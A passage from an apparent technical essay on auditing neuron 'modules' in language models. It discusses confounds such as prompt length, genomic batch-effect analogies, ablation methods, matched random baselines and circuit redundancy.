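A module may also respond to the language of its inputs rather than to what its label describes, since some neurons specialise in particular languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared how strongly each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seven languages. It selected 2,972 neurons, about 0.6 percent of the total, whose activations for one language clearly differed from those for the others. Replacing these activations with the neurons' average for the other languages mostly harmed predictions in the language concerned.

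The results also show how a label can be too narrow. About 93 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Anyone who tested these neurons only on Chinese and English would label them Chinese neurons.

Yu and colleagues' translation prompts were mainly between Chinese and English, so a "translation" module could consist of neurons that respond to Chinese text. Testing the module on mathematics questions in Chinese would help to show whether it does, because they contain Chinese but require no translation.

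### What genomics learned from batch effects

Biologists call a similar problem a batch effect. Measurements of the same biological samples can differ when they are made on different days, by different technicians or with different chemicals. The problem is most serious when the batches coincide with the groups that researchers want to compare.

For example, researchers reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. But the lab work on the two groups had mostly taken place on different dates. When other scientists compared two dates within the same population, they found even more differences. A proposed blood test for ovarian cancer had the same flaw, and US regulators blocked its use until there was better evidence.

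Standard normalisation gives all samples a similar overall distribution of values, but it does not remove batch effects, because particular genes can still differ between batches. Batch effects can also create or even reverse correlations between genes, which matters for any method that groups genes or neurons by how they vary together.

For a language model, the equivalent of a batch is any property of the prompts other than the function in the label. The remedies from biology carry over well:

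- Record each prompt's length, language, source, template and format.
- Balance these properties when collecting prompts, so that every category has a similar mix.
- If the prompts already exist, match each programming prompt with another prompt of similar length, language and format.
- When shuffling, exchange prompts only within groups that share these properties.
- Write new pairs of prompts that differ only in topic or only in surface form.

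*Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?* gives an example of matching. The researchers selected tumour samples of similar size and quality, then compared samples from different hospitals within one batch and samples from different batches within one hospital. Neither comparison showed obvious clusters, so batch effects did not seem to explain the proposed tumour types. However, the researchers could match samples only on recorded properties.

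Removing a confound statistically is less reliable. Oytam et al. (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, warn that any attempt to remove batch effects also removes some of the real signal. Suppose a neuron responds only to mathematics, and mathematics prompts tend to be short, with a correlation of −0.8 between mathematical content and length. Subtracting everything that length predicts would remove 64 percent of the variance in the neuron's response to mathematics. If all the mathematics prompts were short and all the others long, no calculation could separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of length, and the researcher would need new prompts.

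### Whether a module contains more mathematics than expected

An enrichment test checks whether a module contains more prompts from a category than chance would put there. Suppose that 1,000 of 7,000 prompts are about mathematics, and that a module labelled "mathematics" has 700 prompts, of which 200 are in that category. A random selection of 700 would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of

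√(700 × 1/7 × 6/7 × 6,300/6,999) = 8.8

The module is more than 11 standard deviations above chance. Many papers would stop there and treat the label as confirmed.

Now suppose that mathematics prompts are often short and that the module mostly contains short prompts:

| Length | All prompts | About mathematics | In the module | Mathematics expected in the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 560 | 168 |
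| Medium | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 80 | 8 |
| Long | 3,000 | 200 (6.7%) | 60 | 4 |
| Total | 7,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 180 |

The last column is the average result of shuffling the category labels among prompts of similar length while keeping the module fixed. The search for modules doesn't need to be repeated, because it didn't use the categories. A random selection with the module's mix of lengths would contain 180 mathematics prompts on average, so length accounts for 80 of the module's 100 extra mathematics prompts.

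The remaining 20 are about two standard deviations above the new expectation, with a p-value of about 0.02. That would be weak evidence even for a single test. A researcher who compares ten modules with seven categories runs 70 tests, and one or two would give a result this strong by chance.

The length bands must be narrow. If "short" covers 5 to 100 tokens, the module may still prefer the shortest prompts in the band. Halving the width of the bands tests for this. If the expected number then rises from 180 to 190, the original bands were too wide. Errors in the category labels can instead hide a real association, as the faulty lists of gene regulation probably did.

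A label can be inaccurate even when the test result is highly significant. In this example, 500 of the module's 700 prompts are not about mathematics, and 800 of the 1,000 mathematics prompts are in other modules. Researchers should report both proportions next to the p-value.

### Prompts that separate topic from form

If existing prompts don't contain the combinations needed to distinguish two explanations, researchers can write prompts that do. The table shows a small test, with invented results, of whether a module responds to mathematics or to short prompts.

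| Prompt | If it responds to mathematics | If it responds to short prompts | Module's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 × 24?" | High | High | 0.9 |
| The same question within a long story about a bakery | High | Low | 0.2 |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | Low | High | 0.8 |
| The same question within a long article about Peru | Low | Low | 0.1 |

The average changes by 0.1 when the topic changes but the length stays similar, and by 0.7 when the length changes. The module should not be called "mathematics", even though it responds most strongly to a mathematics question.

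Other pairs can test further explanations. Writing "seventeen times twenty-four" keeps the mathematics without the digits, and a history question full of dates has digits without mathematics. Translating all four prompts into Chinese tests whether the language matters. A real study would need many versions of each prompt, preferably by several writers, since one pair can differ in unintended ways. As with held-out prompts, the study should standardise the new activations with the original prompts' means and standard deviations.

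Both prompts in a pair also have to set the same task. If the long story makes the model summarise the text before multiplying, the change in activation may come from the extra task rather than the length. Reading the model's answers helps check that it did what the prompt was meant to test.

### How reliable automatic descriptions are

Most evidence about automatic labels comes from single neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Researchers usually score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict the neuron's or feature's response to other texts, as Heap and colleagues do.

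Such scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines a test in which a language model reads a description and a text with some marked tokens, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Across 1,001 stored test runs for 500 features of GPT-2, the language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on texts that activate the feature and their accuracy on texts that do not, so guessing gives 0.5.

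Chen then tried a rule that only counts the marks and ignores the description and the words, and it reached 0.969. The software that built the test had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the texts that did not activate the feature, compared with 1.9 in the texts that did. The rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating texts had, but a version without this information still reached 0.902 on 500 other features.

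The descriptions were still of some use, however. The language models did not seem to use the number of marks. Chen also tested the descriptions of 49 features on ordinary stretches of text without these clues. Activations predicted from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true ones, compared with 0.01 for descriptions swapped between features. Chen recommends comparing every score with that of the best rule that doesn't use the description.

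A module's label is easy to test. A researcher can give a language model the label and some new prompts, and ask it to predict which prompts activate the module strongly. The researcher then compares the result with predictions made from labels swapped between modules, and with predictions made from the prompts' length and language alone. If the label gives an accuracy of 0.85 and length alone gives 0.83, the label adds little. The test is more informative when the strongly and weakly activating prompts are similar in length and language, because the model can't then use those features to tell them apart.

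People can accurately predict whether a feature will activate when they have a good description of it. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features and predicted whether each would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so typical descriptions are probably less accurate.

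A single label is often too simple for a neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) divided the descriptions of neurons in three language models into separate concepts and found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Even after repeated refinement, the descriptions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on average, measured as a correlation with the neurons' real activations. A module's average response could be simpler than those of its neurons if their unrelated responses cancel out, but a label for that average may then describe few of the neurons.

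*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) notes that a description also depends on the language model that writes it, the model's instructions and the dataset. The activations may not show which earlier words made a feature respond, which can lead to descriptions as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". Researchers can therefore ask several language models for labels, using different samples of prompts, and check whether the labels agree. Agreement would not rule out a confound such as length, which all the models might overlook.

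It makes sense to test whether a module is stable before putting much effort into labeling it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recurred in most of their autoencoders had clearly better description scores than those that rarely recurred.

### What random genes can predict

Researchers also commonly argue that a group of genes or neurons is meaningful because its activity predicts an outcome. Cancer researchers often identify a signature, which is a set of genes linked to some biological process, and show that the signature's activity predicts how long patients survive. They then conclude that the process matters in the disease.

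Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this argument on 295 patients. They found that signatures that should have had nothing to do with cancer also predicted survival, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. More than 90 percent of signatures made of over 100 randomly chosen genes predicted it too.

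They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Twenty-eight of the published signatures were not significantly better than random ones, and 11 were worse than the median random signature.

The main reason was a single hidden variable, the rate at which cells divide. Venet and colleagues measured it with an index of 131 genes whose activity follows a known marker of cell division in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58 percent of all measured genes correlated with this index, so almost any large set of genes contained information about the division rate. Adjusting for the index removed most of the signatures' ability to predict survival. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature wasn't enough, because so many other genes also correlated with the index.

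A later paper about one such signature, *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that Venet and colleagues had tested the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients. It argued that random signatures should fail in other groups, and that a real signature predicts in a particular direction, for example that high activity means a worse outcome. Both are good requirements, but Venet and colleagues had repeated the comparison with random signatures in a second group, where only about 30 percent of the published signatures did better than the best 5 percent of random ones.

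The success rate of random gene signatures depends on the data, so researchers have to measure it each time. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* generated more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted survival in each of three groups of patients, and none did so in a fourth after correction for multiple tests.

### Baselines for classifiers

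Length could do in a language model what cell division does in tumours. If many neurons' averages depend on it, almost any large group of neurons will carry information about length, and about every category of prompt that tends to be short or long. Good predictions from module averages, such as those of Yu and colleagues, therefore need comparison with predictions that use no modules:

| What the classifier receives | What it means if the result is as good |
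|---|---|
| Length, language and format | The categories differ in form, and the modules may reflect only that |
| Averages of random neuron groups of the same size and from the same layers | Almost any grouping of neurons contains the information |
| The same number of principal components | The modules preserve no more about the categories than the strongest patterns in the data |

Principal components are the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in the activation matrix. They are probably the hardest of these baselines to beat, because each component can give every neuron its own positive or negative weight. Yu and colleagues already used principal component analysis to prepare the data for rival clustering methods, so this comparison would have needed little extra work. The researcher should calculate the components from only the 7,000 discovery prompts, then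 apply them to the 1,400 test prompts.

Random groups can be too weak a baseline. With 53,000 neurons in each group, the group averages will be nearly identical, and a classifier trained to keep its weights small may be unable to use the small differences. A fairer baseline computes ten weighted sums over all the neurons, each with a new random weight of +1 or −1 for every neuron. These sums differ much more from each other and retain more of the differences between prompts.

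If ten principal components predict the categories as well as ten modules do, the modules may still be a convenient summary, since a list of neurons is easier to inspect than half a million weights. Venet and colleagues likewise stress that a signature can be useful to doctors even if it reveals nothing about the causes of cancer.

A classifier that can freely weight the average activations of all ten modules can't confirm any one module's label. To test whether a module is correctly labeled "mathematics", the researcher should use that module's average alone and check that it is higher on mathematics prompts than on other prompts of similar length, language and format. The direction matters because a module that is reliably less active on mathematics would predict the category just as well.

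## Testing a module by switching its neurons off

A module may have an accurate label and still contribute nothing to what the model writes. To find out whether it contributes, researchers have to change its neurons' activations and measure how the output changes.

### Measuring the change in the next token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. KL divergence measures how far an intervention moves these probabilities:

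KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is a token's probability before the intervention, *q* is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.03 if the intervention lowers this probability to 0.7, 0.19 if it lowers it to 0.5, and about 0.7 if it lowers it to 0.24.

With this measure, researchers can put numbers on necessity and sufficiency, and on a third property, specificity:

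- **Necessity** is the KL divergence after removing the module.
- **Sufficiency** is the KL divergence after removing all the other neurons in the same layers. Here a low value is the good result.
- **Specificity** is the module's average necessity on its own prompts minus its average necessity on other prompts.

A low sufficiency value means little if the layers hardly affect the output on that prompt, since removing every neuron in them would also change little. The researcher therefore has to check that removing the layers entirely changes the output.

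Specificity can mislead because some prompts are more fragile than others. In this invented example, removing a programming module does three times as much damage on programming prompts as on others:

| Neurons removed | KL on programming prompts | KL on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming module | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Random group of the same size | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.1 |

But switching off random neurons also does more damage on programming prompts. The module's specific effect is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, half the 1.2 you would get from the first row alone.

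### What to put in place of the activations

"Removing" a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and there are three common choices:

| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole activation | The model may only need a constant signal from the neuron |
| The neuron's mean | Its variation around the mean | The mean may contain the information in question |
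| Its value on another prompt (resampling) | What is particular to this prompt | The other prompt adds information of its own |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes an activation as a mean plus a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The two methods can give opposite results, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* using questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by how much setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Zeroing all 12 reduced this preference by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed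 from their average on other questions by only 0.12. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

Standardisation subtracts each neuron's mean before the search for co-clusters starts, so the search groups neurons by their variation. Zero ablation removes both that variation and the mean, which had no role in defining the module, so mean ablation and resampling are fairer tests.

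For mean ablation, the researcher must choose which prompts to average over. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 on programming prompts and 0 on all others, and a tenth of the prompts are about programming. The mean over all prompts is 0.2, so substituting it removes most of the programming signal. Substituting the mean over programming prompts would leave the signal in place and make the module look useless. The researcher must also compute the mean from the original activations, because the matrix Yu and colleagues use contains averages of absolute values. For a neuron that alternates between 3 and −3, the mean is 0, but the matrix would give 3.

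Resampling can mix activations from two prompts in a combination the model would never encounter. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced activations with those from similar prompts that had a few key words changed. On two tasks, replacing a small part of the network did more damage than replacing all of it, possibly because a full replacement gives the model one consistent prompt, while a partial replacement gives it two conflicting ones.

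The choice of ablation matters less in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zero and mean ablation in seven models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in the five models whose units had averages near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages were far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B and also found similar damage, with mathematics scores falling by 41 percent under zero ablation and 36 percent under mean ablation. It's best to run more than one kind of ablation and report any disagreement.

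### Matched random groups

Removing enough neurons damages any model, regardless of what those neurons do. In the syntactic agreement study, mean ablation of the 1 percent of units most relevant to a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88 percent. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 5.82 percent, so about three quarters of the damage did not depend on which units the researchers chose.

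This problem is much larger for Yu and colleagues' modules, which contain about a tenth of the model's neurons. The solution is to compare the module with random groups that have the same number of neurons in each layer and are used about as often. Matching the typical size of the activations and output weights also makes sense, because standardisation treats neurons equally whether their outputs are large or close to zero.

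Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the comparison into their measure of necessity, which uses accuracy instead of KL divergence:

necessity = (accuracy without random group − accuracy without module) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 80 percent, but falls to 70 percent with a random group of neurons switched off and to 30 percent with the module switched off, necessity is 0.5. One random group is not enough, because it could happen to include an important neuron. As with shuffled data, a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random groups.

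The random groups also need to go through the same selection as the module. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) clustered the neurons of GPT-2 Large by their response to a concept such as hate speech. They ranked the clusters by the average effect of switching off their neurons one at a time, then switched off the whole top-ranked cluster. Any random division into clusters also has a top-ranked cluster, so a fair control would make many random divisions, rank the clusters in each the same way, and switch off the top-ranked one.

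Hod and colleagues were already comparing clusters of neurons in image classifiers with random groups in 2021. A harder comparison uses neurons that are important for something else. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* identified the 0.1 percent of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks, then removed them while six models performed each of the other tasks. The average drops in accuracy were:

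| Neurons important for a task in | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Below 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Every group was the same size and was selected the same way, so neither size nor selection method can explain the difference between the two columns. Replacing the activations with zeros, means or values from alternative versions of the problem gave similar results. This is good evidence of specialised neurons, but the researchers found them by estimating their effects on tasks defined in advance, and co-clustering uses neither effects nor tasks.

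Li and Subramani found similar specificity in five smaller models. Removing the neurons for a task lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing the neurons for another task did. When they removed whole MLP layers and attention heads instead, the difference was only 1 to 5 points.

Their neuron groups had a different weakness. They ranked the neurons separately for each example and kept those in the top 10 percent for at least half of the examples. These shared neurons made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's important neurons. A module can therefore be necessary for a task and still omit most of the neurons that matter for a given example.

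### Searching for groups that pass the tests

Shilov and colleagues applied tests of necessity and sufficiency to thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B. They call the groups communities and find them without labels, but from the neurons' estimated effects on the output:

1. Run 10 million text fragments through the model, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each, score every neuron by |activation × gradient|. The gradient measures how sensitive the log probability of the model's top prediction is to a small change in the activation.
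2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. The last two layers are left out because their scores were spread over more neurons.
3. Link two neurons if they appear together among the top five at least five times, and much more often than their individual frequencies would suggest (a z-score of at least 8).
4. Divide the resulting network into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong links inside them. Keep communities of up to 128 neurons.

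To see why step 3 corrects for frequency, suppose two neurons each reach the top five on 10,000 of the 10 million prompts. By chance they would appear together about 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they appear together 40 times, the z-score is about 9.5 and they get a link. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, so 40 more would be well within chance variation.

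The Leiden algorithm has a resolution setting that determines how strong the links in a community must be. Lower settings give larger communities. The researchers tried 14 settings and every combination of them. The best single setting covered 5.74 percent of test prompts, the best two covered 8.13 percent, and the best six covered 10.28 percent. Using all 14 raised coverage only to 10.37 percent, so the main results use the best six. Choosing the settings on the discovery prompts gave the same six, so overfitting to the test prompts is unlikely.

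For testing, Shilov and colleagues used another 10 million prompts, about 8.9 million of which remained after they removed duplicates. They set activations to zero at the last token, and a community explained a prompt if it passed three tests in the same layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required KL |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All neurons in the layers | At least 0.7 |
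| Sufficiency | All neurons in the layers except the community | At most 0.2 |

The last two tests leave on the model's 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. The sufficiency threshold is fairly generous. In the earlier two-token example, a KL divergence of 0.2 allows the likelier token's probability to fall from 0.8 to about 0.5.

Communities explained 10.3 percent of the test prompts, meaning that a small group of neurons could stand in for all the neurons in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7 percent if the same community has to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3 percent for 12 layers. With at most 16 neurons per community, it is 6.7 percent. Because all the attention heads and the other layers keep working during the tests, these figures don't measure how much of the model's behaviour small groups account for.

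The language model GPT-5.6 Terra classified 5,281 of the communities. Common phrases, such as "take into account", made up 42 percent of them. Communities that promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, made up 9 percent and accounted for only 3 percent of the prompts that the classified communities explained. Retrieval and computation accounted for another 3 percent. Most of the communities that pass these tests are therefore much narrower than the "programming" or "mathematics" modules that co-clustering returns.

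### Six neurons that work together after "an"

The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 percent of which ended in "an". The earlier medians (4.99 without its six neurons, and 0.053 with only those six and the always-on neurons) come from prompts ending in "an" that the researchers chose without checking whether the community passed the tests on them.

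Removing all the neurons in the six layers, apart from the always-on ones, gave 3.15, less than removing the six neurons alone. This may be because the other neurons push the prediction in the wrong direction when nothing counteracts them. Removing the six neurons made little difference in some common expressions, such as "to give you an example", presumably because other parts of the model can complete them.

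Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the community passed, kept only its neurons and the always-on ones active in those layers, and removed every possible combination of the six:

| Neurons removed | Average KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| One in layer 14 and one in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Those two and one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

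The strongest neuron, in layer 14, keeps the KL divergence down to 0.68 on its own, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Someone who switched off the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The researchers call this "redundant voting", and the amount of redundancy varies between groups. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

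### Shuffled groups and groups based on activity

A prompt counts as explained if any of thousands of communities passes, and Shilov and colleagues test each community in many combinations of layers. With so many attempts, some communities would pass even if their neurons were unconnected. To measure this, the researchers randomly swapped neurons within the same layer between communities that had each explained at least one prompt. The swaps preserved the communities' sizes and layers and the frequency of each neuron, but changed which neurons were grouped together.

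In the same experiment, they also replaced the score that selects neurons in the first step. These runs started from 1 million prompts instead of 10 million and used the same tests on about 852,000 new prompts. The table gives the share of prompts explained by the first 10,000 communities, starting with those that added the most prompts.

| How neurons were selected and grouped | Prompts explained |
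|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Shuffled membership | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |

The real communities explained more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so it matters which neurons are grouped together. Shuffled groups probably pass the test when they contain one very influential neuron, like the one in the copying community.

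The bottom three rows are the most relevant to co-clustering, because it also groups neurons by activity without considering their effects. In this experiment, groups built that way did no better than random groups, and standardised activations, the closest equivalent to the matrix that Yu and colleagues use, did worst. This fits Lange and colleagues' finding that grouping units by what drives them often gives different groups from grouping them by their effects. Until someone tests co-clusters, these results make the causal claim about them considerably less plausible.

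But this comparison is not a fair test of the groupings, because the neurons in the shuffled groups had already been selected by gradient for their influence on the output, while the activity-based groups were formed without that information. Activity-based groups could therefore put the right neurons together and still do worse. A fairer control would be to shuffle neurons among the activity-based groups, which would keep the same neurons and change only how they are grouped.

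The search also differs from co-clustering. It keeps only five neurons per layer for each prompt, so a neuron that is moderately active on every programming prompt might never appear. It uses only the last token, whereas Yu and colleagues average over the whole prompt. A module that detects early in a prompt that the text is a program could influence many later tokens without being among the most active at the last one. The limit of 128 neurons also excludes modules anywhere near as large as 53,000 neurons.

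A direct test on one of Yu and colleagues' modules might work like this:

1. Choose new prompts, some that activate the module strongly and some that do not, with similar lengths and languages.
2. Select one layer, where the module has about 1,900 of the 18,944 neurons, or use only the neurons that return to the module in nearly every repeated run.
3. At every token, replace these neurons' activations with their values at a random token of another prompt. Avoid first tokens, because their activations are often extreme.
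4. Measure the KL divergence at many positions in the text, not just the last one.
5. Repeat with matched random groups and with the other modules' neurons in the same layer.
6. Compare the effects on the two sets of prompts, then repeat with mean ablation.

If switching off the module changes predictions on its own prompts more than switching off any of 19 random groups of neurons does, and has no larger effect than switching off those groups on other prompts, that would be good evidence that the model uses the module in that layer.

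### Groups of features that are active together

The best evidence that grouping by activity can find groups with real effects comes from sparse autoencoder features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. For each prompt, they linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and left out features active on more than 1 percent of tokens in ordinary text. Each group of connected features formed a component.

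They used questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China and capital city. Setting the China component to zero made the model favour the capitals of other countries. When they also amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". This table gives the share of attempts in which the model's answer changed as intended:

| What they replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
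|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, using just the most influential feature instead of a whole component gave 83, 83 and 75 percent, so the component's other features also contributed. Removing components for one country question left accuracy at 100 percent on the others. The verb components were less specific, and removing them reduced accuracy to between 63 and 73 percent on all three tasks.

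These results show that some groups of coactive features can control the output. The results are unlikely to depend on the original wording of the questions, because Deng and colleagues also tested the components with differently worded ones. But the results don't show how often a coactive group chosen in advance would have an effect. For most questions only two or three components had a large effect, and the researchers selected the ones to use by hand, partly based on the effect of removing them.

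Amplifying a group of neurons also gives weaker evidence about its normal use than removing it does. Pushing the group far above its usual activity shows what it can do to the output, but it may do less when the model answers an ordinary question.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues developed formal tests in 2024 for circuits, subnetworks that researchers believe perform a particular task. Three of their tests set a high standard:

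- The circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it.
- Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- The circuit should contain no connections that it could lose without a noticeable effect.

Shi and colleagues ran three tests on six published circuits. The two circuits that programmers had built into a network passed all three. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and two failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from one of these last two, a circuit that compares years, without making it less faithful to the model.

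Two easier tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the network. When the random connections could come from anywhere, including the circuit itself, removing one of the four no longer did significantly more damage. Anyone reporting that a module "beats random groups" therefore needs to say where the groups came from.

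Comparisons with random groups have since become more common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes this comparison and one with connections chosen for their large weights. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset used to find it.

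The comparison with random groups is still easy to pass, as Yavuz's 12 neurons show. Even the score for how well a circuit reproduces the model can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that a worse circuit sometimes scored higher than a better one the search had already produced, and that changing the type of intervention changed which circuits scored higher.

### When removing a real module changes nothing

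Removing a module can have no effect because other neurons do the same work. Some do it all along, like the six neurons for "an". Others take over only after the removal, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several proposed causes. One is the model's rescaling of its internal state, which makes the remaining contributions relatively larger when a large one disappears.

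The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Eight other heads act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the network's heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. The probability that a backup ranked above an ordinary head was 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The researchers then removed the three main heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became, which raised the probability to 0.94.

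The same approach would work for modules. A researcher can remove module A, module B and then both, and calculate

interaction = KL without both − KL without A − KL without B

If removing either of two modules alone has an effect of 0.05 and removing both has an effect of 3.0, the interaction is 2.9, and the modules probably substitute for each other. With ten modules, there are only 45 pairs to test. A strict partition may make substitutable pairs more likely, since it can split a group of interchangeable neurons between two modules.

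Removing a circuit does not always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what remained and found no compact replacement in any model. The researchers note that a backup could still exist if it is spread over many more connections or if finding it requires different data. This result is therefore stronger evidence against a small backup than against redundancy in general.

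Redundancy also means that more than one group of neurons may be sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and considers it a more basic problem than false positives, because better statistics cannot determine which of several adequate explanations is right. More varied interventions can help distinguish them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a subnetwork that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the combined set. Each subnetwork chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered subnetwork is only one of the ways the model can perform the task.

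Such a subnetwork isn't necessarily a backup for the first. In their experiment, removing the first subnetwork left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, yet the network chose the right name only 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The second subnetwork works when everything else is off, but it evidently does not take over when the first is removed. A module can therefore be both necessary and sufficient on these tests without being unique.

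Yavuz found a similar effect with neurons. A model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* should answer "Scar". Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while the model answered a simpler question, who the main character is, and copied them into its run on the harder question. The model's preferred answer changed to "Simba". Copying activations produced this kind of change in 28 of 32 such cases across three small models, while using 12 random neurons never did.

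Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was fairly unsure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two sets of cases after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative. The pattern makes sense, though, because a small effect is enough to change an answer the model gave with little confidence. Researchers who report that removing a module changes the model's answers should therefore also report how confident the model was before the removal.

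## What an audit should require before trusting a module

An audit should run its checks in order, because there is little point in switching off a module's neurons if the module disappears when the search starts from another seed. The table gives a suggested order and roughly how much compute each check needs, for a model and prompt collection as large as the largest that Yu and colleagues used. A "search" is one complete run of the co-clustering method, and a "pass" is one run of all 7,000 prompts through the model.

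| Step | What the auditor does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Writes down the claim, the measures and the pass marks, and sets aside prompts for later tests | A few hours of work |
| 2. Known modules | Plants 20 modules at each of three combinations of size and strength | 60 searches |
| 3. Null data | Searches 99 shuffled matrices and 99 that keep the covariance | 198 searches |
| 4. Null networks | Searches 19 copies of the model with random weights | 19 searches, 19 passes |
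| 5. Repetition | Searches 100 new samples of prompts with new seeds, then measures the module on another collection | 100 searches, 1 pass |
| 6. Label | Writes prompts that separate the label from other explanations | Several days of work, under 1 pass |
| 7. Intervention | Switches off the module and 99 matched random groups on 600 prompts, with two kinds of ablation | About 18 passes |

At 300 tokens per prompt, a pass through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, or two to three minutes on one modern data-centre chip. All the passes take less than two hours. If a search takes ten minutes, the 377 searches take about 63 hours, so searching takes up most of the computing time. A pilot with one new seed and one untrained copy needs only two searches and a pass, and could expose a very bad module in under half an hour.

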